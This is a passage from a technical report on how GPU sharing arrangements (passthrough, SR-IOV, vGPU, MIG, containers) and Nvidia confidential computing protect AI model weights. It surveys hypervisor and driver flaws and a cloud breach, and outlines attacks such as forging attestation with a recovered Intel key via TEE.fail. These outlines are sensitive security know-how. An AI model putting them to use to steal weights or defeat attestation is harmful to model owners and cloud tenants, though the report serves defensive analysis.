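- The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) covers a September flaw on Arm processors, the family that includes Nvidia's Grace.
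- Wallen, in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*, covers another escape, from October.
- Terra published the AMD flaw in November.

At least four of the five depend on nested virtualization. A VM that only serves a model rarely needs to run other VMs, so an operator can turn the feature off on GPU servers without losing much. Doing so blocks these four and perhaps others that nobody has found yet.

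Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, published a KVM escape that didn't rely on a bug in a program such as QEMU, the first Wilhelm knew of. Each VM has its own copy of QEMU, which runs as an ordinary program, and a careful operator restricts what each copy can access. An attacker who takes over Alice's copy controls her VM and her GPU but may need a second flaw to reach Bob's. KVM is part of the host's kernel, so a flaw there can expose the whole server.

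### The PF driver and VFIO

With SR-IOV, a tenant can attack all these targets as well as the vendor's PF driver. There seem to be no public reports of a guest taking over a host through Intel's or AMD's PF driver, or through VFIO.

This is only weak evidence that the PF drivers are safe. Far fewer customers rent shares of Intel and AMD GPUs than of Nvidia's, so researchers have had less reason to attack these drivers. Intel's PF driver accepts few requests from guests, which is a better reason for confidence. VFIO has been used much more, and it leaves most of the guest's work to the hardware.

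### Flaws in the vGPU Manager

Nvidia has fixed several flaws in the vGPU Manager, but the public records don't all involve an attacker in a guest.

| Flaw | Published | Who can trigger it | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23284 | August 2025 | A malicious guest | Overflow of a buffer on the stack | The attacker runs code, reads or changes data, or causes a crash |
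| CVE-2025-23285 | August 2025 | A guest | The guest can use "global resources" | Loss of service |
| CVE-2025-33220 | January 2026 | A malicious guest | Use-after-free | The attacker runs code, reads or changes data, or causes a crash |
| CVE-2026-24200 | May 2026 | "An attacker", not necessarily a guest | Use-after-free on the stack | The attacker runs code, gains privileges, reads or changes data, or causes a crash |
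| CVE-2026-47574 | September 2026 | Unclear from press reports | Unclear from press reports | Unclear, but the score is 9.9 |

The first flaw, a stack overflow, is the best documented. In a stack overflow, a program writes past the end of a temporary storage area and overwrites nearby data, which can include the address of the code it will run next. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025), a public record of the flaw, reports that a malicious guest might use it to run code. Depending on where in the vGPU Manager it ran, that code could read other tenants' GPU memory or change who has access to it.

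The same record lists no known exploitation, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA made that entry on 5 August 2025, three days after the flaw became public. The entry therefore gives little assurance about what attackers have done since.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-23285* (2025) describes a different kind of mistake, a permission error in which the software let guests use something it should have kept from them. Nvidia's rewrite in Rust would not by itself prevent such a mistake. The damage here was limited to interrupting service, but a similar mistake in the code that allocates GPU memory could expose weights.

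MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026) describes a flaw that an attacker with local access and few privileges could exploit. That attacker could be a guest or someone who already has an account on the host. The latter would be much less dangerous in a cloud where only the provider's staff have such accounts. The flaw affects Nvidia's software on KVM, VMware, XenServer and Microsoft's hypervisor, so an operator could not have avoided it by choosing a different hypervisor. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* lists other flaws from the same month, at least one of which could only interrupt service.

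The flaw with the highest severity score has the fewest published details. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that Nvidia's bulletin of 30 September covered 114 flaws, including a critical one in the vGPU software. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) identifies the critical flaw as CVE-2026-47574, in the vGPU Manager for Linux, and gives its score as 9.9. Neither report says whether a guest can trigger it.

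Nvidia's records for CVE-2025-23284 and CVE-2026-24200 use version 3.1 of the standard scoring system, under which a flaw can score above 9.8 only if its effects spread beyond the component that contains it. If Nvidia scored CVE-2026-47574 in the same way, its score implies that Nvidia judged the damage could spread like this. A guest taking over the host would fit, but so would other attacks.

The same rule makes the earlier scores hard to compare. Nvidia gave CVE-2025-23284 a 7.8 and marked its effects as staying within the affected component. If Nvidia had marked them as spreading beyond it, the same bug would have scored 8.8.

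### Containers and the driver they share

A tenant in a container on the server has no hypervisor to get past and can attack the host's kernel and Nvidia driver directly.

Nvidia's container toolkit is another target. It adds the driver's files to each container that needs a GPU and gives the container access to the right device, partly while running as root on the host. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, which Nvidia rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. While running as root, the toolkit trusted settings from the container's image, the package of files from which a container starts. Anyone who could get a malicious image to run could therefore run code as root on the host.

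Many AI services let customers supply their own images, so untrusted tenants can easily reach the toolkit. MIG would not have helped, because an attacker with root access to the host controls every instance. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

The shared driver is a larger target. Of the 114 flaws in the September bulletin, 98 were in what Nvidia calls its display driver, which AI servers also use. According to Security NEXT, they include out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free errors and faulty access checks, in code that runs in the kernel and in firmware. Nvidia rated 63 of them high severity and 35 medium. Some affect only Windows, and others may need privileges that a container doesn't have. But if an ordinary Linux program can trigger a driver flaw, a program in a container often can too.

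The same driver flaw can have very different consequences in different arrangements. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports a use-after-free, CVE-2026-24187, that scored 8.8 and could let an attacker run code or gain privileges. Suppose Alice can trigger it from her own program:

- In a container on the server, the driver she attacks is the host's. She might take over the kernel and reach every tenant on the machine.
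- In a VM with passthrough or a vGPU, the driver is her own guest's. She gains control of a VM that she already controls.
- In a container inside a shared VM, the driver belongs to that VM. She might reach the other tenants there.

AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the vGPU Manager among the products the flaw affects, along with the ordinary driver and the driver for vGPU guests. It doesn't say whether a guest can trigger the flaw in the vGPU Manager. If so, the host would be less protected from this flaw with a vGPU than with passthrough.

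### The NHN Cloud breach

On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed that an intruder had used a flaw in an Nvidia GPU driver to enter its data center in Gwangju. Faisal (2026) says in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* that the site runs AI workloads for about 200 institutions and companies.

The Korean newspaper report *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹* (이, 2026) summarizes NHN Cloud's account. The first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker used the driver flaw to get into a container. Investigators later found signs that some customers' VMs on the compromised hypervisors had communicated with outside systems. According to Faisal, the company had found malware on those hypervisors.

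NHN Cloud has not explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* notes that the company also hasn't named the flaw, the driver version or the privileges the attacker needed. The published accounts don't specify whether the container had a whole GPU, a MIG instance or some other share of a GPU.

The missing step matters because different routes would call for different defences. If the driver flaw gave the attacker control of a host's kernel, moving tenants from containers to VMs might have stopped the attack. If the attacker found a password or key in the container and used it to log in elsewhere, the way the GPUs were shared may have made little difference. NHN Cloud's response doesn't show which route the attacker took, because the company applied patches but also replaced credentials and, according to Faisal,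 suspended an operations-management tool where it had found the compromise.

Even with these gaps, the case is stronger evidence than a CVE record. An intruder used a GPU driver flaw against a commercial AI cloud, and malware ended up on its hypervisors.

Whether the intruder took any model weights is unknown. NHN Cloud said it had confirmed no leak of personal data, but that doesn't cover weights, which aren't normally personal data. Faisal writes that the company acknowledged exposure of the content of services on the affected VMs, which the other two reports don't mention. The intruder may have had plenty of time to copy weights. KBY Technologies dates NHN Cloud's confirmation of the breach to 5 December, six days after the first attempt, and a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

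### What a compromised host exposes

An attacker who controls the host's kernel can get the weights from any ordinary VM or container on that server. The arrangements still differ in how many tenants one break-in affects and how much more work the attacker must do to steal the weights. The table assumes a server with eight GPUs and no confidential computing.

| Arrangement | Tenants exposed | How the attacker reaches the weights |
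|---|---|---|
| Passthrough, one GPU per VM | Up to 8 | Guest RAM and the GPUs' BARs, often with no GPU driver on the host to help |
| SR-IOV | Up to 64 on MI300X GPUs in their eight-way mode | The PF driver has a record of where each VF's memory is, and Intel's already includes code to copy it |
| MIG-backed vGPUs | Up to 56 on H100s | The vGPU Manager's records and the GPU's copy engines |
| MIG instances in containers on the server | Up to 56 on H100s | The host's Nvidia driver, and the memory of every serving program |
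| MIG instances in containers inside one passthrough VM per GPU | Up to 7 from a break-in to one VM, or 56 from a break-in to the host | That VM's Nvidia driver, or the host's access to guest RAM and BARs |

A breach of a host with fewer tenants can still cause a larger loss. A whole H100 can hold a far larger model than a small MIG instance, so a thief looking for valuable weights may prefer a passthrough server.

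A break-in can also spread over NVLink, for example to other servers that run part of the same model.

An attacker who uses CVE-2026-99312 only to read memory doesn't need to run code on the host, so monitoring software that looks for strange programs there would miss the attack. The Hacker News reports that no guidance exists for detecting past use of the flaw. A less serious flaw, such as CVE-2025-23285, can interrupt a tenant's service without exposing model weights.

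### Why the number of flaws is a poor guide

The September bulletin lists 98 driver flaws and 16 vGPU flaws. These counts don't show that vGPUs are about six times as safe as containers, or that passthrough is safest because it adds no Nvidia software to the host, though the second claim may be partly right.

The GPU virtualization arrangements share software, so one flaw can affect several of them. A vGPU host that uses KVM has all of KVM's flaws as well as the vGPU Manager's. The five KVM escapes from 2026 therefore count against vGPU and SR-IOV as much as against passthrough. CVE-2026-24187 affects both the ordinary driver and the vGPU Manager, so a tally could list it under either or both.

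The totals also depend on how hard people look for flaws. Nvidia's May 2026 update fixed 14 flaws, according to TechRadar, and the September one fixed 114. Researchers probably searched harder or had better tools, since the software is unlikely to have become eight times worse in four months. A low count can mean that few people have looked, as with the PF drivers for Intel and AMD GPUs.

Severity scores don't solve the problem either. The Linux kernel's CVE team scored CVE-2026-99312 at 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6 because it considered only loss of service. DigitalOcean, which had seen the attack work on its own servers, treated the flaw as critical.

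Fixing known flaws also does not steadily reduce the number that remain. Terra traced the AMD flaw to a 2022 security patch that corrected one part of KVM's handling of nested VMs but missed another. The mistake stayed in the kernel for almost four years.

A vGPU host runs nearly everything that a passthrough host does, plus the vGPU Manager, so its tenants have more software to attack. This advantage of passthrough is partly offset because its tenants control a whole GPU, which they can use to probe the IOMMU and the PCIe switches for flaws. Containers that run directly on the server need no hypervisor, but they expose the kernel and a very large GPU driver to every tenant, with no second barrier if a tenant exploits a flaw in either.

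The time between a flaw's publication and its repair also varies widely. DigitalOcean fixed CVE-2026-99312 across its servers with a live patch, which changes a running kernel without a restart. KBY Technologies found that Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on 21 November, three days after Terra published its analysis. The provider OVHcloud spent a week updating tens of thousands of machines to fix Januscape, according to Levrard (2026) in *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*.

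## Which arrangements remove the hypervisor from the trusted computing base?

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor has full access to both the server's memory and the GPU's, according to Nvidia's technical slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*.

*GPU confidential computing* removes this access by combining a confidential VM with a GPU that blocks the host. Nvidia introduced it with the H100. As of May 2026 it worked only with whole GPUs attached by passthrough, and Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* rules out vGPU and MIG.

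Confidential computing also makes a VM escape less useful for stealing model weights. A tenant who used one of the 2026 KVM flaws to take over the host would gain the hypervisor's powers but should still be unable to read weights in another tenant's confidential VM.

### Starting a confidential VM with a GPU

The order of events matters because the owner shouldn't release the key before knowing where the weights will go. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes most of the sequence, and Nvidia's later guides add the release of the key:

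1. The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. A lock blocks all access to GPU memory until firmware has erased it, along with the registers and on-chip memory.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and sets aside most of its memory as a protected region. A firewall stops the CPU from reading that region and from using most of the GPU's control registers. A second firewall blocks other GPUs on NVLink.
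3. The operator starts the confidential VM. The CPU encrypts the guest's RAM with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain, and it records a *measurement*, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that the VM started with.
4. The guest's Nvidia driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret by a Diffie-Hellman exchange, from which they derive their encryption keys. The host carries the messages but can't work out the secret from them.
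5. The guest collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to a verifier.
6. If the evidence passes, a key server sends the guest the key to the weights.
7. The guest decrypts the weights in its protected RAM, encrypts them again for the trip across PCIe and sends them to the GPU.

The firewall in step 2 blocks the host's direct routes to the weights, including BAR1 and any movable window like PRAMIN. The weights themselves are unencrypted in GPU memory because, as Gu and colleagues explain, the GPU can only work on unencrypted code and data. An H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, where it is hard to probe. The RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips, so it also encrypts the traffic between them and the GPU.

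Confidential mode also blocks some less obvious routes of attack. The baseboard management controller can read only basic information about the card's health, and the GPU turns off its performance counters and JTAG, a hardware debugging connection.

If the host resets the GPU to try to read the weights, the GPU destroys its encryption keys and erases its memory, and the guest can't resume where it left off. According to the Nvidia operations guide, the GPU sets up new keys only after a reset, and Nvidia tells operators to turn on persistence mode so that the driver doesn't discard the keys whenever the GPU is idle.

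### Checking the evidence

The key exchange in step 4 doesn't prove that the guest is communicating with a real H100. A malicious host could offer the guest a fake GPU, or a real one in the wrong mode, and collect everything sent to it. Attestation is meant to detect both attacks.

Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100 during manufacturing and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy. This key certifies a second key, which signs the GPU's reports. The verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits, and the GPU includes it in its signed report, so the host can't pass off an old report as new. The verifier then checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia, that nobody has revoked them, and that the firmware matches Nvidia's published reference values. Nvidia runs an online service for these checks. A customer without an internet connection can do them locally but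 may miss a recent revocation.

The GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the CPU or the guest, so Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* combines it with the CPU's evidence and the guest's measurements, all tied to the same random number. The verifier should reject a guest with unexpected software, old firmware or a disabled security feature.

In this scheme, the model's owner builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the weights and writes the policy for releasing the key. Someone else can then run the server. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using the technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, where the model's owner has no control over the host.

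The key server has to enforce the policy. Nvidia's driver keeps the GPU from accepting work until a "ready" setting is turned on, normally after attestation succeeds, but a user inside the guest can also turn it on by hand. A development mode turns it on automatically and leaves the performance counters accessible. Nvidia (2025) states in its August release notes that attestation will identify a GPU in that mode and fail, but a key server that checked only the CPU's evidence would miss it.

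### How the weights cross PCIe

Neither the hypervisor nor devices can access a confidential VM's private RAM. To send the weights to the GPU, the guest marks some of its RAM as shared and uses it as a *bounce buffer*. The host can read this memory, so the guest puts only encrypted data in it.

When Alice's guest loads a block of weights, its driver encrypts the block and writes the result to the bounce buffer. The GPU's copy engine fetches the encrypted block by DMA, decrypts it and stores it in the protected region. The model's answers return by the same path in reverse.

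Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the encryption, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, deals with a host that interferes:

- *Reading.* The encryption mixes in a counter that changes with every message, so two identical blocks look different on the link.
- *Changing.* Each message carries a tag that only someone with the key can compute. If the host alters one bit, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails.
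- *Replaying.* Both ends keep their own count of messages. A message that the host recorded earlier and sends again has the wrong count, so it also fails.

The host can still see when data moves and how much. In the slides for their paper, Gu and colleagues also report that the driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GSP but not the command queue's bookkeeping data. They found the queue in a large area of memory by searching for a table whose first entry contains the table's own address. The bookkeeping data doesn't expose the weights, but it might show a host when the guest is issuing commands, much as a neighbour on a shared GPU can learn from timing.

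AES-GCM weakens as more data is encrypted under one key, so systems normally change keys periodically. As of August 2025, Nvidia's software could not do this on Blackwell GPUs or in its eight-GPU mode for Hopper. Nvidia warned that an attacker with full control of the system could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it, and suggested restarting the VM to get new keys. This probably matters little when serving a model, because the weights cross the link once and the text that follows is tiny by comparison.

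### What TDISP changes

Bounce buffers add a copy, and the guest's CPU has to encrypt everything in software. This slows loading; Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s, compared with roughly 50 GB/s without encryption.

The *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol* (TDISP) is a PCIe standard that avoids the detour. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the general term for a protected area such as a confidential VM. TDISP works with *Integrity and Data Encryption* (IDE), in which hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic:

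1. The guest checks the GPU's identity and firmware.
2. The GPU locks the settings that affect security, such as the addresses of its BARs.
3. The guest accepts the GPU, and the CPU then lets it read and write the guest's private RAM.
4. If the host later changes a locked setting, the GPU leaves its trusted state.

With TDISP, the weights can go straight from private RAM to the GPU at close to the link's normal speed, but the guest has to trust the GPU more. A faulty or malicious GPU can read the guest's private RAM, including any keys there, while a bounce buffer would limit it to the shared pages. The hypervisor stays outside the trusted computing base in both designs.

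The CPU, the GPU and their firmware must support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must pass IDE traffic through. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described TDISP as a future option for the B100 and B200, and Nvidia's release notes that month listed only modes with bounce buffers.

### What Nvidia supports

Nvidia's *confidential containers* package all this for use with Kubernetes. Each group of containers runs in its own confidential VM, with GPUs attached by passthrough. The first production version, 1.0.0, came out in May 2026. The table combines the support list for 1.0.0 with Nvidia's *Release Notes* for 1.1.0, which add the B300.

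| How the VM gets the GPU | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough of one GPU | Yes | Yes | Not on the list |
| Passthrough of several GPUs | Only all eight on a board, with Protected PCIe | Up to eight B200s or B300s, with NVLink encrypted | Not on the list, though Nvidia advertises protection for a whole rack |
| SR-IOV virtual function or vGPU | No | No | Not on the list |
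| MIG instance | No | No | Not on the list |

Nvidia's page on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, says that the chips are in full production and that confidential computing covers the entire Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus connecting its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. If it works as described, a model too large for one server could stay protected across a rack. Neither page explains whether tenants could divide the rack, or a single Rubin GPU, among themselves.

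The list also leaves out the GH200, GB200 and GB300, which use Nvidia's own Grace CPUs. All the CPUs on the list come from AMD or Intel. An operator can't assume that a Blackwell GPU supports confidential computing just because the B200 does in an ordinary server.

#### How many confidential VMs fit on a server

Nvidia's documents conflict on whether several customers can have confidential VMs on one server. *Supported Platforms* requires all the GPUs on a host to go to one confidential VM, for both single-GPU and multi-GPU passthrough. Taken literally, this would rule out single-GPU passthrough on any server with more than one GPU. The *Release Notes* for the same version apply the rule only to multi-GPU passthrough, and the driver notes from August 2025 had already introduced support for several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU.

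Nvidia probably means the narrower rule, but an operator who plans to put eight confidential customers on an eight-GPU server should confirm this with Nvidia.

The documents agree that every GPU on the host must be in confidential mode. This is stricter than the original plan, which let the hypervisor switch each GPU's mode as needed and run ordinary and confidential VMs side by side.

### The missing mode for shared GPUs

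Nvidia originally planned to let several confidential tenants share one GPU. In July 2023, Nertney listed three ways to assign GPUs to a VM: one whole GPU, several whole GPUs, or part of a GPU through vGPU and SR-IOV. The paper stated that all three could map directly to confidential modes and that every H100 would support them.

Nvidia's later technical documents no longer offer the third option. The August 2025 white paper describes only single-GPU and multi-GPU passthrough, and a footnote states that VMs do not share the GPUs. Nvidia's operations guide from late 2025 lists MIG as unsupported, and the confidential containers documents from 2026 rule out vGPU as well.

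A customer noticed the change and asked about it on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*. Another user thought the hardware might support confidential computing with MIG but had not tried it, and the customer could not get the two to work together.

Nvidia's marketing pages are out of date. On its Hopper architecture page, Nvidia still advertises up to seven MIG instances, each isolated "with confidential computing at the hardware and hypervisor level", and on its MIG page it extends the claim to Blackwell. The technical documents are more reliable because they list the configurations that Nvidia has tested and supports.

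Nvidia doesn't appear to have explained why it dropped the idea. Judging by vGPU's design, one difficulty is probably that the vGPU Manager runs on the host and needs to allocate GPU memory, map it into BAR1 and direct the copy engines. Confidential mode prevents the host from doing these things. To share a GPU confidentially, Nvidia would have to let firmware that each tenant could check divide the memory, and show that the tenants were isolated. Researchers have found leaks between MIG instances, which would make that isolation harder to promise.

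TDISP may eventually help, because it allows a guest to accept a single virtual function instead of a whole device. But the GPU would still have to keep each function's memory separate without help from the host's driver.

### Protected PCIe

A model that needs eight H100s has to use *Protected PCIe*, a mode that gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs on the board and all four NVSwitch chips. Traffic between the VM and the GPUs is encrypted and crosses PCIe through bounce buffers, but traffic between GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted. According to its announcement of the mode, Nvidia left out NVLink encryption to improve performance.

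Giving the VM everything on the board reduces this risk, because no other tenant's GPU can receive the traffic. Attestation covers the switches' configuration as well as the GPUs', so the owner can check the whole board before releasing the key.

The remaining threat is someone who can attach a probe to the connections between the GPUs. During normal serving, that person would see partial results, which could expose users' conversations but not the weights. Loading can expose the weights if the serving software sends them to one GPU and that GPU passes them to the others over NVLink, where they travel unencrypted. An owner worried about probes can have the guest send each GPU its share of the weights over PCIe instead.

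Protected PCIe also supports only one configuration, an air-cooled board with eight Hopper GPUs and four switches. An operator can't split the board into two four-GPU confidential VMs, so a customer whose model needs three H100s would have to rent all eight.

Blackwell removes the compromise because its NVLink hardware can encrypt traffic at nearly full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum. Software support came later. Nvidia's August 2025 white paper described eight-GPU confidential VMs with encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes allowed only one GPU per VM and called the limit temporary. A user in the thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver version 590.

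### What it costs to serve a model

Once a model has loaded, most of its work takes place inside the GPU, where confidential computing adds no encryption on Hopper or on the HGX Blackwell boards. The slowdown comes mainly from starting that work, because the guest has to send each command securely. A model that issues many short pieces of GPU work therefore slows down more than one that issues fewer long ones.

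Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests on a server with B300 GPUs. The tests ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion 8-bit parameters. It is too large for one B300, so the tests also used encrypted NVLink. Nvidia ran the same VM with and without confidential computing. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long.

| Requests at once | Throughput lost with 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost with 8,192-token prompts |
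|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average performance loss across the 14 tests was about 4%, and only two tests reached the 98% of normal performance that Nvidia gives in its summary. In the worst case, an operator would need about 108 confidential GPUs to do the work of 100 ordinary ones.

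These results are Nvidia's own, and two details could make them look better than a customer's. Nvidia measured time to first token but left it out of the published table. It also ran the ordinary VM without symmetric memory, an optional feature, and doesn't say whether that feature works in confidential mode. If it doesn't, an operator who uses the feature now would lose more performance by switching to confidential mode than the table shows.

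The results also depend on recent software. Nvidia and its partners changed two open-source serving tools, SGLang and FlashInfer, to reduce the number of separate launches and keep copies from blocking other work. Older versions could be noticeably slower.

Results on the H100 are similar. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found an overhead below 7% for typical language model requests and almost none for larger models and longer texts.

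Loading takes longer too, but that matters mainly to a provider that frequently swaps models in and out to follow demand.

For a small model, not being able to share a GPU adds far more to the cost than encryption does. A 7 GB model could share an H100 with six others under MIG, but in confidential mode its owner has to rent the whole GPU. The owner can run several of its own models in the same VM, but can't share the rental cost with other customers.

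Confidential mode also lacks GPUDirect RDMA, so network traffic for a model that spans several servers has to pass through guest RAM. Nvidia requires a paid license for production use. With some older versions of QEMU, the host needs twice as much RAM as its VMs can use.

### What the owner still has to trust

Removing the hypervisor from the trusted computing base leaves several other components in it. The table draws on Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, which sets out who is responsible for what.

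| Who or what | What the owner relies on it to do | What could happen if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The CPU's maker and firmware | Keep the hypervisor out of guest RAM and sign truthful reports | The host could read the key and the weights, or fake the evidence |
| Nvidia's GPU and firmware | Keep the firewall closed and report the GPU's real state | The host could read GPU memory |
| The verifier and key server | Release the key only to approved systems | An attacker could get the key and decrypt a copy of the weights |
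| The guest's image and serving software | Handle the weights without leaking them | A remote attacker could copy them from inside the VM |
| The server's operator | Keep the machine running | The model would stop, but the weights should stay secret |

The arrangement in the first row has the worst security record. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential VM has full authority over its GPU, so anyone who breaks into the VM also defeats the GPU's protection. They cite a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's designs. In *RMPocalypse* (2025), for example, Schlüter and Shinde attacked the table in which an AMD processor records which VM owns each page of memory. A malicious hypervisor could break the VM's protection by changing eight bytes of the table while the processor was still setting it up. AMD released a fix, so an owner's key server should reject CPUs with outdated firmware.

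Outsiders know much less about the GPU because most of the software involved is closed, and researchers can't always tell which component does what. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia assigned attestation to one of the GPU's security processors in a talk and to another in its patents. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the discrepancy doesn't change the security argument, but it shows how much customers have to rely on what Nvidia tells them, and Nvidia also runs the service that checks its GPUs.

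Of the components listed, the owner can do most about the guest's software. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* says that every component able to access the unencrypted weights, including the program that serves the model, has to be inside the attested boundary. That program also accepts text from the internet. Attackers who find a flaw in it can read the weights from inside, and neither the CPU nor the GPU will stop them. Attestation would still pass, because it shows that the VM started with the approved software, not that the software has no bugs.

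The operator can switch the server off, cut its network connection or refuse to start the VM. An owner who needs the model to stay available has to protect against that with a contract or a second provider.

### Attacks with physical access

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can open the server. For example, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) targets the connection between the CPU and its memory modules.

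AMD and Intel servers encrypt a confidential VM's RAM so that the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Researchers put a small circuit board between a DDR5 memory module and the motherboard and recorded the encrypted traffic. They couldn't decrypt it directly, but they could work out a program's secret key by watching for repeated values while the program computed a digital signature. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The attacker also needs administrator control of the host, which a dishonest operator would have.

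One of the keys they recovered was the one an Intel server uses to vouch for its attestation reports. With it, an attacker can defeat the GPU's protection without touching the GPU:

1. The attacker starts an ordinary VM, whose RAM the host can read, and attaches a genuine H100 in confidential mode.
2. The H100 produces a genuine report. The attacker forges the CPU's report, so that the VM appears to be confidential.
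3. The key server accepts both reports and sends the key to the weights.
4. The attacker reads the key from the VM's RAM and decrypts the weights.

The attacker has to take apart only one server. The stolen key keeps working, even on other machines, until Intel or the key server's owner stops accepting it.

A related attack, *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester and colleagues, 2025), needed a device costing about $50, but it worked on older DDR4 memory.

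AMD replied that it did not plan a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel took the same position. Nvidia said that physical security in the data center reduces the risk.

Nvidia's own documents had been less clear about which physical attacks were in scope. Its August 2025 white paper set the goal that devices inserted on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code", and excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. TEE.fail used such a device on DDR memory, with equipment a hobbyist could afford. Nvidia's later threat model says without qualification that confidential computing does not protect against physical attack.

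TEE.fail requires inserting a circuit board into the machine, so it doesn't undo the protection against an intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely. The danger comes from the operator's staff and anyone else who can reach the machines. The owner can reduce this danger by having the key server accept only particular servers, identified by their hardware, in a building with guards and cameras. The owner then has to trust whoever runs that building, often the same company that runs the hypervisor.
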